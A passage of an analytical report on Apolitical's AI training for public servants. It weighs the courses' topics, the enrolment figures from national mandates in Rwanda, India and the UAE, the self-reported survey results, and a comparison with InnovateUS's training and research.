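The most popular topic drew more than three times as many registrations as regulation. Part of the gap may come from repeated sessions, because registrations are counted by topic. The masterclass *How to Use AI to Speed Up Your Work in Government* (2025), for example, returned "by popular demand". The Campus was also smaller in May 2024 than it later became, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the prompt masterclass took place less than four months after the regulation event and attracted more than twice as many registrations.

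The figures are decent evidence that Apolitical's audience prefers practical help, but poor evidence of how much regulation training governments need. Nearly every official writes emails and reports and only a few draft AI rules, but a mistake by one of those few can affect a whole country.

A worldwide course on regulation would be hard to write because laws differ so much between countries. One approach is to teach a single country's rules, as Apolitical has done before. In November 2023 it announced "Building AI Confidence in Government", a course for UK-based learners that it developed with the UK's Central Digital and Data Office. The course was to explain the latest guidance on using AI in UK government. Another approach is to compare countries. *Regulating Algorithms*, a one-hour InnovateUS workshop in February 2026, covered how governments separate high-risk from low-risk automation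 and what rights they give people to seek redress.

In August 2026, Apolitical and India's Capacity Building Commission, which oversees training for Indian officials, began defining good AI governance for public officials and their institutions. Their announcement does not mention a new course, but the work would be an obvious basis for one.

### AI agents and the most capable systems

None of the six outlines mentions AI agents, which are systems that can look up information, use other software and carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The outlines also don't mention dangers particular to the most capable AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The lessons may still discuss these subjects, especially in "AI Fundamentals", where risk is a main topic. An official who needs them can ask Apolitical before enrolling.

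The Campus's live teaching on safety has concentrated on more familiar problems. In Apolitical's *Let's Talk About AI Ethics and Safety* (2026), speakers from the State of Maryland, UNESCO and the consultancy Assessed Intelligence discussed how to use AI responsibly. The advertised risks were bias, privacy, accountability, transparency and misuse. Most officials will meet these risks first, and "misuse" could include serious crimes as well as careless use at work. But the event's description does not mention AI that acts against its users' wishes.

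Basic training should cover agents because they change what officials have to check. If a chatbot drafts a letter containing a false promise, a council officer can correct it before posting, but an agent with access to the council's email could send the letter before anyone checks it. Learners therefore need to know not only how to judge text, but also which actions an agent may take alone, when it must stop for approval and how to undo its mistakes.

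Other organisations have begun to teach public servants about AI agents. InnovateUS's *Working with AI Agents in the Public Sector*, a series of four live sessions, started in November 2026. InnovateUS describes agents that prepare case files and analyse applications for officials, and others that help residents find and apply for benefits. A government that has never bought an agent could therefore still have to deal with those that residents use.

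Apolitical is well placed to catch up. The Google.org fund in which it is a partner also supports agentic AI, so Apolitical should soon have real projects to draw on. In September 2026 its academic partner, Stanford HAI, published a discussion in which three Stanford academics examined unexpected behaviour by agents, self-improving AI and whether a kill switch would make advanced AI safer. Apolitical could adapt that material for "AI Fundamentals" without building a new course.

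## How many officials have taken the courses, and do they work?

On 19 May, Apolitical (2026) announced that the Campus had trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries, and it had published no higher figure on its news page by August. Most of these officials took the introductory course through a government programme, often because their employer required it. Learners rate the courses highly and many say they feel more confident, but Apolitical's published results do not show whether officials use AI better afterwards.

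### What the totals count

Apolitical has changed what it counts over time, so its totals do not form a single series.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 13,000 | People who received training in the pilot phase |
| July 2025 | 100,000 | All visitors who used Campus tools and content |
| July 2025 | More than 62,000 | People enrolled in a course |
| May 2026 | 500,000 | People "trained", with no definition |

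Apolitical put the figure of "100,000 public servants" at the front of its 2025 report, and explained only in a footnote that this included everyone who had visited the site or platform to use Campus material. About 62,000 people had enrolled in a course. Apolitical gave no overall number for how many finished, but it described the courses as equipping more than 60,000 public servants with new capabilities, which assumes that everyone who enrolled learned something.

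It is also unclear whether the 500,000 people enrolled, finished or are a mixture of both. In the announcement, Apolitical writes that Rwandan officials "completed" the training and that Indian officials have "taken" it, but in the headline on its news page it describes all 500,000 as still "training". The Rwandan completions are therefore the most clearly defined part of the total, though learners can finish the course without passing a test.

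If the 500,000 are enrolments, the Campus added roughly 42,000 people a month between July 2025 and May 2026. It would then have needed to add about 68,000 a month to reach one million by the end of 2026.

Other parts of the Campus grew more slowly over the same ten months. The online community grew from about 10,000 members to 30,000, and completed AI Readiness Checks rose from 4,000 to nearly 9,000. The number of people trained in May 2026 was about eight times the number enrolled in July 2025. National programmes explain most of the difference.

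### Rwanda's compulsory course

Rwanda accounts for nearly 200,000 of the half million. Its Ministry of ICT and Innovation and its Ministry of Public Service and Labour made the introductory course compulsory for the entire public service. According to Apolitical, at least 76% of the Rwandans who finished are frontline workers, which would be about 150,000 people.

Apolitical does not list their jobs, but they probably include many teachers and health workers, whom it does not generally admit to its own platform. The largest group of Campus learners may therefore be outside the course's intended audience. A nurse could still benefit from learning that AI makes mistakes, but an exercise about refuse collection and parliamentary transcripts has little to do with her work.

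According to an anonymous blog post, *Rwanda Takes the Global Lead* (2025), staff got an hour of working time a day for the training and faced disciplinary action if they didn't submit a certificate by 31 January 2026. These details are unconfirmed. If they are right, Rwandan officials had time to study properly, but also a strong reason to click through the lessons whether or not they were learning anything.

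### India and the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Apolitical and India's Capacity Building Commission announced that they were bringing the introductory course to 31 million public servants through iGOT Karmayogi, the government's online training platform. By May 2026, 100,000 of them, about one in 310, had taken it. India and Rwanda together make up about 60% of the Campus total. Rwanda, a far smaller country, has twice as many learners as India, most likely because it made the course compulsory.

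According to Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory*, the United Arab Emirates required more than 54,000 federal staff to take the introductory course on Jahiz, the government's own training platform. Two months after the launch, 50.5% of those enrolled had finished, or about 27,000 people if all 54,000 had enrolled by then.

Apolitical calls this a "striking example of the power of momentum". It is a respectable start for a course of about four hours, but hard to judge without knowing the deadline. Apolitical did not give a newer completion rate in May 2026. The mandate may have mattered more as an example to others. When Apolitical (2025) publicised it, Scott said other government leaders were looking to make similar commitments.

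Almost all these figures come from Apolitical, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. The governments offer some support. Wafa Farhoud, a senior project manager in the UAE government, recommends the Campus on Apolitical's site. *Minister Nkulikiyinka Presents Rwanda's Vision on Artificial Intelligence*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Public Service and Labour, lists AI training for public servants among the initiatives the minister described at an international labour conference. That supports the claim that Rwanda has a programme, but not the figure of 200,000. A government considering a mandate could ask Rwanda or the UAE for completion records.

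### Newer partnerships

Brazil's National School of Public Administration arranged to adapt the courses and host them on its own platform, which is open to the country's whole public sector. Ukraine's training centre for chief digital transformation officers received 200 free licences for Apolitical's platform. Google launched the Campus in Nigeria with the communications ministry in October 2025 (Amonimo, 2025, *Google Partners With Nigeria to Train Civil Servants in AI Skills*).

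The most recent programme is for officials across Africa. According to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026), the African Development Bank launched it in September with Google, Apolitical and an AI centre co-led by the United Nations Development Programme. Applicants must already work on AI in areas such as public services or digital infrastructure. Participants can take the fundamentals, leadership and procurement courses. This programme will probably add fewer people to the total than a national mandate would, but the courses should suit them better.

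### What learners report

Apolitical's evidence of success consists of self-reported outcomes, meaning effects that learners say the courses had on them.

| Result | Published | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 75% feel more confident using AI tools and techniques | May 2026 | Not given |
| 84% agree the Campus made them more effective at their job | May 2026 | More than 10,000 |
| 87% agree the training was relevant to their daily work | May 2026 | More than 10,000 |
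| 8.6 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend a course | July 2025 | Not given |

These are good scores. If the 10,000 responses came from a random sample of learners, the margin of error on the 84% would be less than one percentage point. But they represent only about 2% of the people trained, and Apolitical does not explain who received the survey, when they answered or which courses they had taken. People who gave up on a course or rushed through a compulsory one may have been less likely to reply.

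Relevance is the result learners can judge best, because they know what their jobs involve. The 87% figure suggests that Apolitical has succeeded in fitting the material to government, at least for those who replied. Effectiveness is harder for them to judge. An official may notice that a chatbot drafts a letter in a minute but forget the 20 minutes spent correcting it.

A confidence score is useful only alongside a measure of skill, because greater confidence can be a bad sign. Someone who learns that chatbots invent facts may sensibly become less confident in using them, which would count as a failure in the survey. Someone else might finish the course overconfident and start pasting unchecked answers into official letters.

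### Does confidence lead to better work?

Apolitical argues that training makes officials more confident with AI, that confidence leads them to use it more, and that this use improves services. Based on more than 4,500 responses, it reports that officials who feel confident with AI use it more often and find more valuable applications for it.

This link does not show that training caused either the confidence or the use. People may become confident because they use AI often, and a job with a lot of drafting could encourage both. Apolitical compared confident officials with less confident ones. To measure the effect of training, it would need to compare officials who took the course with similar officials who did not.

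The last step in the argument is weaker still. Scott said that "more responsible AI usage" would mean better public services, but the correlation she had just cited was with how much people use AI, which would include irresponsible use such as putting confidential case files into a chatbot every day.

Apolitical also relies on individual stories. One in its 2025 report features Edward Kipkalya, who took "AI Fundamentals" and then ran sessions for young public servants in Kenya. The headline quotes him as saying that "at least half" of the people he was engaging changed their perspective, but the text below gives the share as 40%. Apolitical does not explain the difference, or say how many people were involved or how the change was measured.

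The story is also only indirect evidence about the course, because the young public servants attended Kipkalya's sessions rather than the course itself. Many arrived afraid that AI would take their jobs, and some left seeing it as a source of jobs and smarter services. This change in attitude does not show that they became better at using AI or judging its risks.

A more modest and believable example comes from Belgium. Iason Foscolos, a manager in the federal public service, encouraged his team to explore Campus material, and colleagues began bringing him ideas, including an AI search tool to help citizens find services. The team had not gone beyond discussing the tool, so the example shows only that the material can start useful conversations.

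### How InnovateUS compares

InnovateUS, the American provider that Google.org also funds, is a useful comparison because it has published research on similar training. According to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an October 2026 article about InnovateUS's first research report, the provider has trained more than 250,000 public professionals. That figure isn't directly comparable with Apolitical's total, which is about twice as large, because it includes workshops as well as courses, and training in human-centred design and data analysis as well as AI.

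InnovateUS's courses overlap with Apolitical's. Its *Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector* page lists free, self-paced courses on using generative AI and running AI projects, with separate training for government lawyers. The basic course, a series of short videos, covers how to protect sensitive information more carefully than Apolitical's introductory course does.

InnovateUS has also benefited from a mandate. In February 2026, Washington, DC required all its employees and contractors to take an InnovateUS course within 90 days of being notified, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). By October, InnovateUS had trained 32,981 workers there, more than in Indiana or Ohio, both much larger.

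InnovateUS's learners appear to have less experience with generative AI than the officials in Apolitical's polls. McCue (2026) reports in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* that nearly two-thirds of the learners had never used it at work. In Apolitical's July 2025 poll, 82% of respondents were using it. InnovateUS may attract more beginners, but the gap is another reason to doubt that Apolitical's polls represent public servants in general.

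Apolitical and InnovateUS have similar evidence about results but draw different conclusions from it. InnovateUS also found encouraging gains in confidence after training, but Reboot Democracy calls the effect on everyday work and on services for residents "the bigger question", which InnovateUS has yet to answer. According to The Living Library, InnovateUS set up a research programme, the Observatory of Public Sector AI, partly to find out which training leads to better services. The Observatory is not an independent evaluator because it is part of InnovateUS, but its caution makes its findings easier to trust.

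### Evidence from actual work

Two cases in the same article come closer to showing what happens on the job. Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it for tasks such as drafting and research. That figure is the employees' own estimate. It also reflects the tool as well as the training, so untrained staff with the same tool might have saved nearly as much.

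In the other case, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria, who had received no AI training, used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court. The worker entered confidential details about the family and did not notice that the generated text played down signs of danger. Nobody can know whether a course would have prevented this. But a course should teach people to keep confidential information out of public chatbots and to spot dangerous errors in fluent drafts, and both skills could be tested.

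Apolitical also cites government trials of AI tools in the UK and Australia, involving more than 25,000 public servants, in which training was associated with greater confidence. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the Campus, but staff who were already keen on AI may have been more likely to seek training.

Neither Apolitical's 2025 report nor its May 2026 announcement includes before-and-after tests of learners' knowledge or a comparison with untrained officials. Many governments are not well placed to produce this evidence themselves. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that American states were moving quickly on AI policies and experiments but more slowly on measuring results.

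A national mandate would be a good opportunity to test the courses properly. A ministry could randomly choose which departments take the course first. A few months later, before the others start, it could give staff in both groups the same chatbot draft containing a serious error and count how many find it. It could also check whether they remove confidential details before asking a chatbot for help. Every department would still get the training, and the main drawback would be a short delay for some.

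iAfrica reports that Nigeria's programme includes assessments to measure progress, so Nigeria may already be collecting some of the evidence needed to tell whether the training works. Scores from before and after the course would be more informative than a confidence survey. Evaluators would still need a comparison group, because officials who use AI every day may improve without any training.
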